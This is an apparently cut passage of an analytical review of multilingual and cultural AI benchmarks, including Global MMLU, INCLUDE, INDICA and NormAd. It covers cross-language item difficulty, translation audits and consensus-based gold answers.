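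The sensitive set has 792 questions, or 28% of the sample. Among questions that needed knowledge of a particular region, 84.9% concerned North America (64.5%) or Europe (20.4%). Of the cultural tags, 86.5% were for Western culture, and about three-quarters of those questions were about the United States. Examples include a question about what contributed to the drafting of the US Constitution and one about warranties under American commercial law.

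Most of these questions have the same right answer everywhere, unlike a question about whether wine is a polite gift. The problem is what the test measures. A model can raise its Swahili score by learning more American law, which few Swahili speakers will ask about, but not by learning the law of Kenya or Tanzania.

The 28% figure is a rough estimate. The annotators' guidelines were broad and counted logical fallacies, Hume's philosophy and imperial units as cultural or regional knowledge. Annotators tagged every sampled question in the Moral Scenarios subject because the instructions refer to moral standards in the US. On the other hand, the sample gives every subject equal weight, while the full exam has far more questions on law than on chemistry. Law is one of the humanities, where annotators tagged 68% of questions, so the share in the full exam is probably higher than 28%.

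The team also copied the labels from English to the other 41 languages, so the audit couldn't detect any questions that look neutral in English but become harder for cultural reasons when translated.

### Whether the rankings change

Singh and colleagues ranked 14 models on the full sample and on each of the two sets. On average across languages, 3.4 models changed rank on the neutral questions and 5.7 on the sensitive ones. In Chinese, 12 of the 14 models changed rank. Most changes were small, though. On the sensitive questions, they totaled 7.3 places per language, or about half a place per model.

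The contrast between the two sets is also partly due to their size and subject mix. Neutral questions make up 72% of the full sample, so a ranking based on them is bound to resemble the full ranking. The humanities account for 56% of the sensitive questions and science, technology, engineering and maths (STEM) for 3%, whereas 45% of the neutral questions are STEM. A model that is good at maths and poor at history would change rank between the sets even if culture played no part.

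A shorter version, Global MMLU Lite, reduces this problem by using 200 questions of each kind per language and balancing the subjects better. Models scored higher on the sensitive questions than on the others in the full comparison, but lower in the balanced set. Singh and colleagues report that rankings still changed more on the sensitive half, so subject mix is probably not the whole explanation. They recommend reporting the two scores separately, which adds almost no work for developers.

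### A test for individual items

The second assumption, that translation leaves each question equally hard, needs a check on individual items. Item response theory, which testing organisations use to analyse exams, provides one. Its simplest model gives each test-taker an ability θ (theta) and each item a difficulty *b* on the same scale:

P(correct) = σ(θ − b), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x))

When ability equals difficulty, the chance of a correct answer is 50%. Software estimates abilities and difficulties together from a table of right and wrong answers.

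Suppose an item has a difficulty of −0.5 in English and 1.0 in Swahili after an analyst has aligned the two scales. A model with θ = 0.5 then has these chances:

English: σ(0.5 − (−0.5)) = σ(1.0) = 73%

Swahili: σ(0.5 − 1.0) = σ(−0.5) = 38%

The alignment matters because each language's scale has its own zero point. If every item seems harder in Swahili, the models may simply be worse at Swahili, and that is no reason to suspect any one item. An item shows differential item functioning (DIF) if it is harder or easier than expected after allowing for the overall difference. The usual way to make that allowance is with anchor items, which the analyst assumes behave alike in both languages. (Test makers can use the same device to link an old release of a test to a new one.) The procedure goes like this:

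1. Choose as anchors the items whose difficulty ranking changes least between languages.
2. Compare their average difficulty in the two languages. If it is 0.2 in English and 0.9 in Swahili, the Swahili scale sits 0.7 too high.
3. Subtract 0.7 from every Swahili difficulty. An item at 1.7 moves to 1.0, which is still 1.5 above its English difficulty of −0.5.
4. Compare this shift with its uncertainty. If each estimate has a standard error of 0.3, the difference has one of √(0.3² + 0.3²) ≈ 0.42. The shift is about 3.5 times as large, so chance is an unlikely explanation.

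With hundreds of items, a few will pass step 4 by chance. Analysts therefore adjust the threshold so that they expect no more than, say, 5% of the flagged items to be false alarms.

The result is reliable only if the anchors are. If a clumsy translation made every item harder by the same amount, including the anchors, step 3 would subtract the added difficulty and the test would not detect it.

### What happened with about 100 models

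*Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?* (Dhar, Peng and Søgaard, 2026) applied these methods to two translated benchmarks. For Global MMLU, 103 models answered 400 questions in each of seven languages. For MGSM, a set of 250 school maths problems, 102 models answered every question in 11 languages.

Dhar and colleagues also fitted a model with a second property for each item, its discrimination *a*:

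P(correct) = σ(a(θ − b))

An item with high discrimination sharply separates strong models from weak ones. To see whether difficulty and discrimination survive translation, researchers measured how similarly the items ranked across languages, from 0 (no agreement) to 1 (identical rankings). For difficulty, agreement in the simplest statistical model was 0.54 on MGSM and between 0.51 and 0.66 across subject areas of Global MMLU. For discrimination, it was only 0.19 on MGSM and between 0.13 and 0.32 on Global MMLU.

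This matters when people shorten a benchmark to save money, because they often keep only the most informative items. Dhar and colleagues chose half of the Global MMLU items using results in one language, then compared the AI models' ranking on those items with their ranking on the full test in another language. The correlation was 0.88 when they chose items with the simplest statistical model, and 0.78 when they also accounted for each item's discrimination (how well it separates strong AI models from weak ones). A short test that works well in English may therefore work less well in Japanese.

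The anchor test flagged 31.8% of the tested items on Global MMLU and 48.3% on MGSM as harder or easier than in English. Rates on Global MMLU ranged from 21% in Spanish to 69% in Swahili. The average shift was 1.5, the same as in the worked example. Dhar and colleagues conclude that the instability is specific to particular items rather than a uniform effect of the language. The percentages leave out the anchors, the most stable quarter of the items, so the shares of all items are closer to 24% for Global MMLU and 36% for MGSM.

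Agreement on the difficulty ranking was higher for STEM and medicine (0.65) than for the remaining subjects (0.56). Dhar and colleagues attribute this to the well-defined facts and reasoning in science questions. But STEM also had the highest share of flagged items (45%), and the humanities had the lowest (24%). Both results can be true because items can keep their order while the distances between them change. For example, three items with difficulties of −1, 0 and 1 in English might have difficulties of −3, 0 and 3 in another language, which leaves the ranking the same even though two of the items have shifted a lot. So it's safer to say that translation preserves the difficulty ranking of science items than that it preserves each item's difficulty.

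The MGSM result is also a reason not to treat DIF as a measure of culture. School arithmetic has much less cultural content than an exam that includes US history, but a larger share of the MGSM items showed DIF.

All the models in this study had fewer than 20 billion parameters, so the results may not hold for the much larger models that most people use. This limit probably matters most for Swahili. A model that guesses on a four-option question has a 25% chance of being right, and the one-parameter model doesn't account for this. If small models mostly guess in Swahili, all the Swahili items will seem about equally difficult, and the test will flag the items that were easiest or hardest in English, even if they were translated well. Some flags may also reflect quirks of one model family, since many public models share an origin.

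### What a flag doesn't explain

Suppose the test flags a probability question about baseball as too hard in Swahili. The translator may have used the wrong word for "inning". The translation may also be fine, but the question may require knowledge of baseball, which is unrelated to probability and rarely mentioned in Swahili texts. Or the models may really be worse at probability in Swahili than at the other topics in the exam.

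The statistics look the same in all three cases, but the right response differs. A mistranslation needs correcting, and the baseball setting needs replacing with a local one. If the models are worse at probability in Swahili, the item should stay, because the benchmark is meant to reveal that kind of weakness. Deleting every flagged item would make performance look more equal across languages, partly by removing evidence of real differences. Someone who knows both languages and the subject has to read the item and decide which case applies.

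### The Icelandic audit

In *Who Benchmarks the Benchmarks?* (Ingimundarson, Friðriksdóttir and colleagues, 2026), three researchers with a background in Icelandic linguistics read samples from 12 tests used for Icelandic and labelled each item as valid, flawed or severely flawed.

One of the tests was MMLU-IS, a machine translation of MMLU that is separate from Global MMLU (which doesn't cover Icelandic). Less than 10% of the sample was valid, but the exact figure means little because the sample had only 28 items and the three readers often disagreed about them. The result for HellaSwag-IS, a machine-translated test of common sense, is much clearer, since none of the readers found a valid item among 250. By contrast, they found no severely flawed items in a sample of 109 from WinoGrande-IS, another common-sense test, which people had translated and adapted to Iceland.

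Some of the errors would be hard to find without reading Icelandic. In the reading test Belebele, the correct answer to one question was the country Turkey, but the Icelandic version has *kalkúnn*, the bird. Belebele's makers said human experts translated it without machine translation, which Ingimundarson and colleagues doubt. In a set of American school science questions, the translation replaced foreign names with Icelandic ones. This is a reasonable form of cultural adaptation in general, but it changed Louis Pasteur to "Louis Guðmundsson" in a question about his treatment of milk. Another question in the set is about low rainfall in Nevada, and a perfect translation wouldn't make it more relevant to Icelandic schools.

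The language model Claude 3.5 Sonnet produced two Icelandic versions of these science questions. The readers judged 55% of the sample valid in one and 20% in the other. The name of the translation system and a developer's assurance that people did the work are therefore poor guides to quality, and checking even a small sample is more informative.

The audit didn't measure whether the flaws change the ranking of models, an important gap that Ingimundarson and colleagues acknowledge. A model might well choose the bird by elimination, and awkward Icelandic may not stop it from understanding a question. The readers also knew that some of the tests were machine-translated, which could have made their judgments stricter. Dhar and colleagues know which items behave differently, but they didn't have people read those items to find out why. A team that applied both checks to the same items could see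 which translation errors affect scores and focus its reviewers on those.

### INCLUDE: exams that people already take

Another option is to skip translation and collect each country's existing exams. For *INCLUDE*, Romanou, Foroutan and colleagues (2024) gathered 197,243 questions from 1,926 exams in 44 languages and 52 countries. The questions came from school and university exams, professional qualifications in fields such as medicine and law, and tests for driving and marine licences. About 40% came from existing benchmarks, and native speakers checked the rest against the original documents.

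In INCLUDE, a question about Greek law is in Greek, and the people who set the exam in Greece chose the gold answer. Global PIQA applies a similar principle to everyday common sense.

As with other locally written tests, INCLUDE's scores are less comparable across languages. The anchor method can't fix this because it needs shared questions, and the Greek and Korean parts of INCLUDE, for example, have none in common. Demand for direct comparison remains strong. *MMLU-ProX*, a more recent translated exam, has the same 11,829 questions in 29 languages. Language models translated the questions, and experts then reviewed them.

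A locally written exam also may not be about local matters. Romanou and colleagues classed 34.4% of INCLUDE's questions as independent of region, such as those on maths or physics. To save money, they labelled whole exams instead of single questions, so a question about general anatomy could get the same label as one about national prescription rules if both came from the same medical exam.

The new edition addresses several of these problems. Romanou, Grandury and colleagues (2026), in *INCLUDE-2.0*, expanded the collection to 91 languages, 86 countries and more than 220,000 questions, and labelled every question separately. The labels distinguish four kinds of knowledge:

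- Region-agnostic questions have the same answer everywhere, as in maths.
- Region-conditional questions have answers that depend on the country, such as the voting age.
- Region-anchored questions are about widely documented facts, such as a major historical event.
- Region-embedded questions are about facts found mainly in local sources, such as the name of a folk instrument.

Four commercial models scored an average of 14.5 percentage points lower on region-embedded questions than on region-anchored ones. This is consistent with the idea that models learn about a country mostly from what the wider world has written about it. But GPT-5.5, one of the models tested, assigned the labels, and it agreed with human annotators on only 76% of a sample. It had to judge whether major English reference works cover a fact, and it may have tended to label the facts it had learned as covered, which would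 exaggerate the gap.

INCLUDE-2.0 also pairs each question with an English translation, so researchers can compare a model's answers to the same question in two languages. This table shows the percentage of correct answers for two of the four kinds:

| Model | Region-agnostic, original language | Region-agnostic, English | Region-embedded, original language | Region-embedded, English |
|---|---|---|---|---|
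| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 81.1 | 75.5 | 75.2 | 63.3 |
| GPT-5.5 | 78.7 | 76.0 | 72.5 | 63.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 77.0 | 76.0 | 67.0 | 60.8 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 72.1 | 73.2 | 62.5 | 55.7 |

On region-embedded questions, all four models scored 6 to 12 points higher in the original language than in English. They may recall local facts more easily in the local language, but GPT-5.5 also made these translations, and translating into English can damage a question too. The region-agnostic questions give a rough estimate of this damage because they require no local knowledge. On those, the change from the original language to English ranged from a loss of 5.6 points for Gemini to a gain of 1.1 for GPT-5.4-mini. Subtracting each model's change from its loss on the region-embedded questions leaves a loss of 5 to 8 points. Translation may explain part of that as well, since the name of a folk instrument is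 harder to translate than a maths problem.

Most of the open models that Romanou and colleagues tested showed the reverse, scoring higher overall in English than in the original languages. Qwen 3-8B, for example, scored 59.3% in English and 54.5% in the original languages, so its weaker skills in those languages seem to lower its score more than translation does.

Questions taken from local exams can go out of date. When a country changes its speed limit, the licensing authority writes a new question, but the benchmark keeps the old answer until someone replaces it. In the first INCLUDE, 18.8% of questions were about laws, regulations or official procedures, whereas annotators of MMLU thought that only 2.4% of its questions had answers that could change with time. Exams also favour subjects in which an authority can declare one answer correct, so they are a good source of questions about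 a country's traffic rules but a poor one for customs that vary between families or regions.

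## INDICA: one country with several right answers

INDICA is a benchmark about everyday life in India, with separate gold answers for the North, South, East, West and centre of the country. Madhusudan, More and colleagues presented it in *Common to Whom?* at the 2026 meeting of the Association for Computational Linguistics. They object that most cultural benchmarks use country as a proxy for culture, which is hard to defend for India, with its 28 states and 22 official languages.

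One of INDICA's questions is "What is the most common gift given to new parents?" The gold answer is jewellery in the North, bangles in the South, clothes in the East and West, and jewellery and sweets in Central India. A benchmark with a single answer for India would be wrong for at least three of the five regions.

### Making the questions and answers

The team took its topics from the Outline of Cultural Materials, a catalogue that anthropologists use to sort information about societies into more than 700 subcategories. It chose 18 subcategories, such as gift giving, diet, and streets and traffic, in eight domains, and kept 39 of the topics GPT-4 suggested. The team then wrote a few sample questions for each topic, had GPT-4 write more in the same style, and removed any that were ambiguous, repetitive or about official institutions, which left 611 questions.

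The team recruited five people from each region on Prolific, a website for paid surveys. Each had spent more than half their life in the region and answered all 611 questions in their own words. The questions were split across 41 forms that took 20 to 67 minutes each, so at $8 an hour, paying all 25 people must have cost between about $2,700 and $9,200.

For each question, a region received a gold answer if at least four of its five respondents said the same thing, and "N/A" otherwise. GPT-4o first judged whether the answers matched, and two of the researchers checked every case. The team dropped 96 questions on which no region reached agreement and kept 515, with a total of 1,630 regional gold answers.

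### How far the regions agree

All five regions have a gold answer on 132 of the 515 questions, and they agree on 52 of those, or 39.4%. Madhusudan and colleagues conclude that everyday cultural knowledge in India is mostly regional. Their abstract gives the 39.4% as a share of "questions" without mentioning the 132. As a share of all 515 questions, agreement is only about 10%, but that isn't a good measure of regional difference either, because the other 90% includes 383 questions on which at least one region had no gold answer, as well as the 80 on which the regions gave different answers.

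The rates by domain use all the questions in each domain as their base:

| Domain | Questions | All five regions agree |
|---|---|---|
| Traffic and transport | 53 | 22.6% |
| Education | 58 | 13.8% |
| Clothing and adornment | 59 | 13.6% |
| Communication | 47 | 12.8% |
| Interpersonal relations | 86 | 10.5% |
| Finance | 53 | 7.5% |
| Food | 50 | 6.0% |
| Festivals and rituals | 109 | 1.8% |

The contrast between the top and bottom of the table is believable. Traffic rules are much the same across India, while the answer to a question about harvest-festival games was *jallikattu* (a bull-taming sport) in the South and kite flying in Central India. The order in the middle means little, since education, clothing and communication differ by only one or two questions.

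The results also depend on what counts as the same answer. INDICA counts "silk" in one region and "silk and cotton" in another as a disagreement. GPT-4o was more lenient and found agreement among all five regions on 75 of 106 questions (71%), which the stricter human reviewers cut to 49 (46%), according to a table in the appendix. (The main text has 52 of 132, so the two counts don't quite match.) Bangles are jewellery, so a lenient reader could say that North, South and Central India agree about the gift. That might even be the better reading for a guest who wants advice on what to buy.

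### What five people can show

Suppose that a share *p* of a region's people would give a particular answer. If the five respondents are a random sample, the chance that at least four of them give it is

P = 5p⁴(1 − p) + p⁵

For *p* = 0.6 this is 0.26 + 0.08 = 0.34. The last column of the next table shows how often all five panels would reach agreement on an answer that is equally common in every region.

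| Share who would give the answer | One panel agrees on it | All five panels agree on it |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 34% | 0.4% |
| 70% | 53% | 4% |
| 80% | 74% | 22% |
| 90% | 92% | 65% |

The rule makes errors in both directions. When 80% of a region shares a custom, the rule misses it about one time in four. It also turns a 60% majority into the gold answer about one time in three, and a model that gives the other 40%'s answer is then marked wrong. Madhusudan and colleagues' instructions to GPT-4 described shared knowledge as at least 70% agreement within a group, but a custom at exactly that level would get a gold answer only about half the time.

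The last column gives good reason to distrust the 10% figure. Even if 80% of people in every region shared a custom, INDICA would record it as common to all of India only 22% of the time. The 39.4% figure is more reliable, because the 132 questions behind it exclude any on which a panel failed to agree. If everyone gave one of two answers and the regions didn't differ, fewer than 2% of questions would by chance get five gold answers that weren't all the same. INDICA has 80 such questions among its original 611, or 13%.

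But many people answer with a list, and the strict matching rule can then make similar regions look different. Suppose that in every region 90% of people mention silk and 60% also mention cotton. Even when all five panels agree on silk, cotton will usually reach four mentions in some panels and not in others, so identical regions would get different gold answers almost nine times in ten. GPT-4o's lenient count is less affected because it required only one shared item. GPT-4o still found no common answer on 31 of 106 questions, so regional differences are real, though probably smaller than the headline figure suggests.

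These calculations assume random samples, but a Prolific panel isn't a random sample. Madhusudan and colleagues acknowledge that it may lean towards Indians who speak English and spend time online. They also define South India as five states and three territories, so the panel had too few members to include someone from each. The gold answer for when South Indian shops offer discounts is Diwali and Pongal, but Pongal is mainly a Tamil festival, and shoppers in Kerala would expect sales at Onam.

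The same five people also answered every question for their region, so one unusual respondent can affect the whole set. The East has gold answers on 276 questions and the West on 354. Madhusudan and colleagues take this as a sign of greater diversity within the East, but it could equally be the result of one vague respondent. If one person's answers never match, the other four must all agree to produce a gold answer. For a custom that 80% of people share, this lowers the chance of a gold answer from 74% to 41%.

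A larger panel would greatly reduce the random error. With 50 people per region and a cut-off of 70%, an answer that 80% of people would give passes 97% of the time, and one that 60% would give passes about 10% of the time. Total pay would rise tenfold, to between $27,000 and $92,000. The survey for KoBBQ cost far less, but its respondents chose from fixed options. Free-text answers take longer to write, and someone has to decide which ones match.

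INDICA marks 37% of its region-question pairs "N/A". This label can mean that a region is divided, that a question has many good answers, or that the panel happened to disagree by chance. INDICA's scoring ignores these pairs, so a model loses no points for confidently naming one custom where a region has several, although INDICA was meant to expose this same mistake at the national level. Publishing how many respondents gave each answer would at least distinguish a 3–2 split from five different replies.

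### What the models' scores mean

Madhusudan and colleagues tested eight models, the newest from late 2025. In one task, each question names a region, as in "In South India, what is the most common gift given to new parents?", and the model answers in one sentence. Gemini 3 Flash graded these answers by comparing them with the gold answers. Depending on the model, it graded 13.4% to 20.9% of answers as fully correct, 61% to 75% as partially correct, and 11% to 18% as wrong.

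The low "fully correct" rates are weak evidence of ignorance. The judge was told to mark an answer down to "partially correct" if it added anything to the gold answer, "even if factually correct". In a sample of 100 partially correct answers from Claude Sonnet 4.5, 89 had only this fault. For example, the gold answer for ornaments that men in Central India wear daily is rings, and Qwen3-VL lost half a point for listing a chain, a wristwatch and a thread as well as a ring. If three of the five respondents had also mentioned chains, the gold answer would still have been rings alone, so a model can lose credit for repeating what most of the panel said.

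Madhusudan and colleagues think the extra detail comes from a generic picture of Indian culture, and some of it probably does. But the scoring can't distinguish true additions from false ones. Qwen3-VL had the highest share of fully correct answers and also the highest share of wrong ones, so which model ranks best depends on which of these measures is used.

In the other task, the question names no region and the model chooses between regional answers. Across 79 questions, an even spread would give each region about 20%. The models chose Central India's answer 25% to 29% of the time, the North's 22% to 26%, the West's 13% to 18% and the East's 13% to 19%. Madhusudan and colleagues suggest that the models learned from text dominated by Hindi and Bollywood, but they did not test this.

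All eight models lean the same way, but the evidence is weaker than the published significance tests imply. Those tests treat 30 runs of each question as 30 independent observations. If a model gave the same answer every time, the largest test statistic would fall from 209 to 7, below the 9.5 needed for significance at the 5% level. The models' answers do vary between runs, so the correct value is somewhere between 7 and 209.

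An even spread is also a questionable standard of fairness. If the question doesn't name a region, a sensible guess is the answer most Indians would give, which favours the more populous regions. The gift question is also flawed. Its options are jewellery, bangles, clothes and sweets, and jewellery counts only as the North's answer, although Central India's answer included it too.

### Estimating who knows the answers

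INDICA gives all five respondents an equal vote. Cultural consensus theory, a method from anthropology, instead weights informants by how much they seem to know and also checks whether a shared answer exists. Romney, Weller and Batchelder (1986) developed it in *Culture as Consensus* for fieldworkers who know neither the right answers nor which informants to trust. It assumes that people who know a subject well agree with one another more than people who are guessing.

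Let *Dᵢ* be the probability that informant *i* knows the answer to a question with *L* options. An informant who doesn't know it picks an option at random. Two informants can match because both know the answer, because one knows it and the other guesses it, or because both guess the same option. Adding up these chances gives

P(match) = DᵢDⱼ + (1 − DᵢDⱼ)/L

If *M* is the share of questions on which the two actually match, then

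DᵢDⱼ = (LM − 1)/(L − 1)

Each pair of informants supplies one equation, so three people are enough to find all three values. Suppose Asha, Binod and Chitra answer a long list of yes/no questions about gifts:

- Asha and Binod match on 86% of them, so the product of their values is 2 × 0.86 − 1 = 0.72.
- Asha and Chitra match on 72.5%, which gives 0.45.
- Binod and Chitra match on 70%, which gives 0.40.

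Asha's value is √(0.72 × 0.45 / 0.40) = 0.9. Binod's is then 0.8 and Chitra's 0.5.

These values determine how much each person's answer counts. For yes/no questions, the weight is ln[(1 + D)/(1 − D)], which is 2.9 for Asha, 2.2 for Binod and 1.1 for Chitra. If Asha says jewellery is a usual gift and the others say it isn't, "no" outweighs "yes" by 3.3 to 2.9, but the probability that "no" is correct is only 59%. If only Binod says no, the probability that "yes" is correct is 86%. A benchmark could publish these probabilities, whereas INDICA gives only a gold answer or "N/A".

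The method assumes that informants answer independently, that the questions are about equally hard, and that one set of right answers applies to everyone. If the last assumption holds, a single factor, knowledge of the shared answers, should explain most of the pattern of matches. To test this, the analyst checks whether the first factor is several times larger than the second and whether every informant is positively related to it.

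Romney and colleagues applied the test to beliefs about 27 diseases in a Guatemalan town. When 24 people sorted the diseases into contagious and non-contagious, the first factor accounted for 69% of the variance and the second for 8%, so people clearly shared a set of beliefs about contagion. When 23 people said which diseases needed "hot" or "cold" remedies, the first two factors accounted for 23% and 20%, and 11 of them had negative values on the first. Many writers had described the hot-cold system as a shared belief in Latin America, but these people had no common version of it, even though a majority vote would have produced an answer for almost every disease.

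The method recovered all but one of the correct answers to 40 true-or-false general knowledge questions from the responses of 41 students. It missed one because most of the students wrongly believed that an actor named Burton had starred in *Spartacus*. Agreement shows only what people commonly believe, so a popular misconception about a custom would also pass the test.

The theory also shows when small panels are enough. If informants know 70% of the answers on average, nine of them can settle 95% of yes/no questions with 99% confidence. Romney and colleagues make this claim only for subjects on which people agree strongly. It may hold for which side of the road to drive on, but it is less likely to hold for the choice of a gift.

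INDICA's raw answers would suit this kind of analysis because all 25 people answered the same questions. With free-text answers, *L* is so large that *DᵢDⱼ* nearly equals the match rate. An analyst could test whether all 25 people share one set of answers or divide by region. A vague respondent in the East would get a low weight, and the other four would no longer have to be unanimous.

The theory's name for *D*, "cultural competence", can mislead. A Muslim respondent on a mostly Hindu panel might know her own community's customs perfectly and still get a low *D* because her answers differ from the majority's. *Harnessing Collective Intelligence Under a Lack of Cultural Consensus* (2023) builds on a later version of the theory that allows several sets of shared answers in one population, which suits a country like India better.

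### Consensus theory applied to language models

*Carefully Considering Culture* (Pothugunta and Lalor, 2026) used the theory to compare ten language models with people in ten countries, not including India. The human answers came from the World Values Survey, an international survey of beliefs and values. Each model answered 146 of the survey's questions as if it were a person from each country. Running the ten models with six versions of the prompt produced 60 simulated respondents per country.

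Pothugunta and Lalor measured agreement by correlating respondents' answers, without the guessing formula. They then compared people's consensus answers with the models', and how strongly each group agreed. The models agreed with one another more strongly than people did on both religious values and science and technology. Their consensus answers matched people's on 80% to 100% of the questions about religious values, but on only 36% to 48% of those about science and technology. A score based only on consensus answers would not show that the models understate how much people differ.

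The design makes some of this uniformity likely. In most of the prompts, models are asked how "someone from" a country would answer, which encourages a typical reply. The 60 respondents are ten models answering six times each, and seven of the ten belong to the Qwen and Llama families, so the respondents are far from independent. Match rates also aren't comparable between topics, because the science questions use a ten-point scale and the corruption questions, where the match was 80% to 88%, use a four-point scale.

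Some of the questions don't suit the theory at all. The "happiness and well-being" set asks how often the respondent's family went without food, medicine or shelter in the past year. People in Japan or the Netherlands may nearly all answer "never", but they would agree because they are prosperous rather than because they share cultural knowledge. This set also produced the only statistically significant difference between ethnically diverse countries and more uniform ones. Romney and colleagues had warned that data on preferences would need other kinds of models, and data on hardship surely does too.

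### How finely to divide a population

Dividing India into five regions represents it better than treating it as a single group, and smaller groups would represent it better still. A panel with five people from each state and territory would have 180 members, and paying them at INDICA's rates would cost between $20,000 and $66,000. With 50 people from each, enough to make the threshold fairly reliable, the cost would be between $200,000 and $660,000.

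Each state would still contain differences of class, caste, religion and age. A wealthy family in Chennai may give new parents gold bangles, while a poorer one gives clothes, and neighbours of different religions may bring gifts to different ceremonies. Madhusudan and colleagues list caste, religion, gender and the urban-rural divide among the factors INDICA leaves out. Splitting every state by those four would produce hundreds of groups, many of them too small to recruit on a survey website.

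The right way to divide the population depends on the topic. Many traffic questions could have one national answer, while festivals may need answers by state and religion. Researchers could record each respondent's state, religion, caste, age and income, then use the consensus test to find which of these traits separate the answers on a given topic, and divide the population only by those. Where people still disagree within a group, as they may about gifts, the gold answer should include every common reply and the share of people who gave each one.

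## NormAd: judging behaviour with and without the local rule

INDICA scores models against people's answers about what is usual where they live. In NormAd-ETI, or NormAd for short, the model reads short English stories about etiquette in 75 countries and judges whether a character's behaviour is socially acceptable. Some questions state the local custom, to test whether the model applies it, and others withhold it.

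Rao, Yerukola and colleagues (2024) designed *NormAd* to measure what they call cultural adaptability. Earlier tests mostly checked knowledge, with questions such as whether it is okay to eat with the left hand in India. Rao and colleagues argued that a model must also adjust its judgement to whatever context a user supplies, as people do when they live abroad.

### One story at three levels

In one story, Michael has dinner at his friend Tom's house and empties his plate to show how much he enjoyed the meal. The story is based on Egyptian etiquette, and the gold answer is that his behaviour isn't acceptable. The model judges the story at three levels of context:

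- **Specific rule:** The correct thing is to leave a little food on the plate, as a sign of abundance and appreciation. The model only has to compare the story with the rule.
- **Value and country:** The value is respect and appreciation for the host's effort, and the country is Egypt. The model has to work out how Egyptians express that value. Without the country, the value could easily mislead, because in many places an empty plate is a compliment to the cook.
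- **Country only:** The model sees "Egypt" and has to know the custom.

If Egyptians stopped leaving food on their plates, the country-level gold answer would become wrong, while the rule-level answer would still be correct because it follows from a rule printed in the question. But a question that includes the rule mostly tests reading, as Rao and colleagues acknowledge, and a model can answer it correctly without knowing anything about Egypt.

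The customs come from the Cultural Atlas, an Australian educational website based on interviews with communities around the world. GPT-4 turned these customs into stories, rules and values. Paid annotators checked a sample of 300 and agreed with 87% of the gold answers. Rao and colleagues note that the Atlas records only the dominant customs of each country, so NormAd has the same weakness that INDICA was designed to avoid.

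In the first tests, GPT-4 judged 88% of the stories correctly when given the local rule, compared with 96% for two graduate students on a sample. When given only the country, the best models scored 51% to 56%.

### What "neither" means

The model can answer "yes", "no" or "neither". To produce the "neither" stories, which NormAd labels neutral, Rao and colleagues gave GPT-4 customs from a different cultural cluster (a group of countries with similar answers to surveys about values). Their instructions to GPT-4 described the right answer to such a story as "Irrelevant", so a neutral label means that the rule has no bearing on the story. But the test prompt did not explain "neither", and the models could have interpreted it as "it depends" or "I can't tell".

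*When "Neutral" Means Irrelevant*, a November 2026 audit by Singh, Pathak and colleagues (not the Global MMLU team), examined the consequences. In one example, Maria arrives early, greets her host warmly and thanks her before leaving. The rule paired with this story is to dress neatly and avoid old or dirty clothes. GPT-5.6 correctly answered "neither" when it saw the rule. It answered "yes" when it saw the value (personal presentation) and the country (Peru), and "no" when it saw only the country.

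Someone told only "Peru" could not know that the gold answer depends on a rule about clothes. The gold answer itself is also doubtful, because Peruvians presumably have customs about arriving at someone's house and greeting the host, and these would apply to what Maria did.

Neutral stories make up 797 of the 2,615 in the current release, or 30.5%. A model that never answers "neither" therefore can't score above 69.5%. With only the country shown, Gemini 3.8 Flash judged none of the neutral stories correctly and 94% of the others, which gave it an overall score of 65%.

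### Asking two questions instead of one

Singh and colleagues argue that NormAd's single answer combines two judgements, applicability (whether the norm has any bearing on the action) and conformity (whether the action follows the norm). They tested five small open models and two commercial ones, GPT-5.6 and Gemini 3.8 Flash. The models answered NormAd's original question and a separate question about each judgement. The conformity question allowed only "yes" or "no" and was asked only about the 1,818 stories to which the norm applies.

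Accuracy is a poor measure of applicability, because a model that always says the norm applies would be right 69.5% of the time. The audit uses Youden's J instead:

J = sensitivity + specificity − 1

For applicability, sensitivity is the share of neutral stories for which the model labels the norm inapplicable. Specificity is the share of the other stories for which it labels the norm applicable. If a model gets 80% of the neutral stories and 90% of the others right, J is 0.8 + 0.9 − 1 = 0.7. A model that always labels the norm applicable gets 0 + 1 − 1 = 0. Perfect answers score 1, and a negative score is worse than chance.

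Averaged over the seven models, the results were as follows:

| Context shown | Accuracy on the original question | Neutral stories answered "neither" | Applicability J | Conformity J |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Specific rule | 0.784 | 47% | 0.629 | 0.876 |
| Value and country | 0.612 | 14% | 0.237 | 0.679 |
| Country only | 0.546 | 5% | 0.045 | 0.534 |

Without the rule, models lose nearly all ability to tell which stories are neutral, but they can still often tell good manners from bad. Neutral stories account for more than half of the fall in accuracy between the top and bottom rows (13 of 24 points). Rao and colleagues attributed the poor results on these stories to overconfidence and a tendency to agree. That may partly explain the results when models can see the rule, but when they are given only a country, the question doesn't contain enough information.

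Given only a country, Mistral-7B and Gemini both scored low on applicability (J = −0.05 and 0.15), but they made opposite errors. Mistral-7B wrongly treated the country's norms as irrelevant to 91% of the stories to which they applied. Gemini made this mistake only 2% of the time, but it missed most of the neutral stories, to which the norms did not apply.

The fall in conformity, by contrast, probably reflects gaps in cultural knowledge. In 22 of the stories, someone breaks a Latin American custom about gifts. Given only the country, GPT-5.6 accepted the behaviour in 19 of them and Gemini in one. NormAd's combined score understates this difference because both models also lose almost all the points for neutral stories.

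### Why rewording the question isn't enough

Singh and colleagues tried to fix this by telling the model what "neither" means. They tested a one-sentence instruction to choose it if the norm doesn't apply, and a longer version that defined all three answers. As a control, they added a vague sentence that allowed "neither" whenever the situation was not clearly one thing or the other. They also tried a four-option question that combined relevance with acceptability, with options such as "relevant, and the action violates it".

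| Wording | Neutral stories found, rule shown | Neutral stories found, country only | Other stories wrongly called neutral, country only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 47% | 5% | 6% |
| "Neither" defined | 80% | 17% | 15% |
| All three answers defined | 73% | 8% | 6% |
| Vague sentence | 66% | 19% | 17% |
| Four options | 94% | 69% | 59% |

When the rule was shown, defining all three answers in the prompt raised the share of neutral stories identified from 47% to 73%, while accuracy on the other stories barely changed (92% before, 93% after). This wording gives an applicability J of 0.68, slightly better than the 0.63 from the separate question. Singh and colleagues' claim that no single prompt recovers the two judgements separately seems too strong for this level. The vague sentence produced over half of the gain from defining "neither", so for many models the prompt apparently only had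 to state that this answer was allowed.

When only a country is shown, no wording separates neutral stories from the others well. J, which is the difference between the last two columns apart from rounding, never exceeds 0.10. With the four-option question, the model finds most of the neutral stories only because it calls most stories neutral. A clear definition of "does not apply" helps little when the model is not shown the rule.

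Separate questions don't supply the missing rule either, but they show which judgement failed, so a low overall score doesn't hide a model's knowledge of manners.

### Why the separate questions fail for small models

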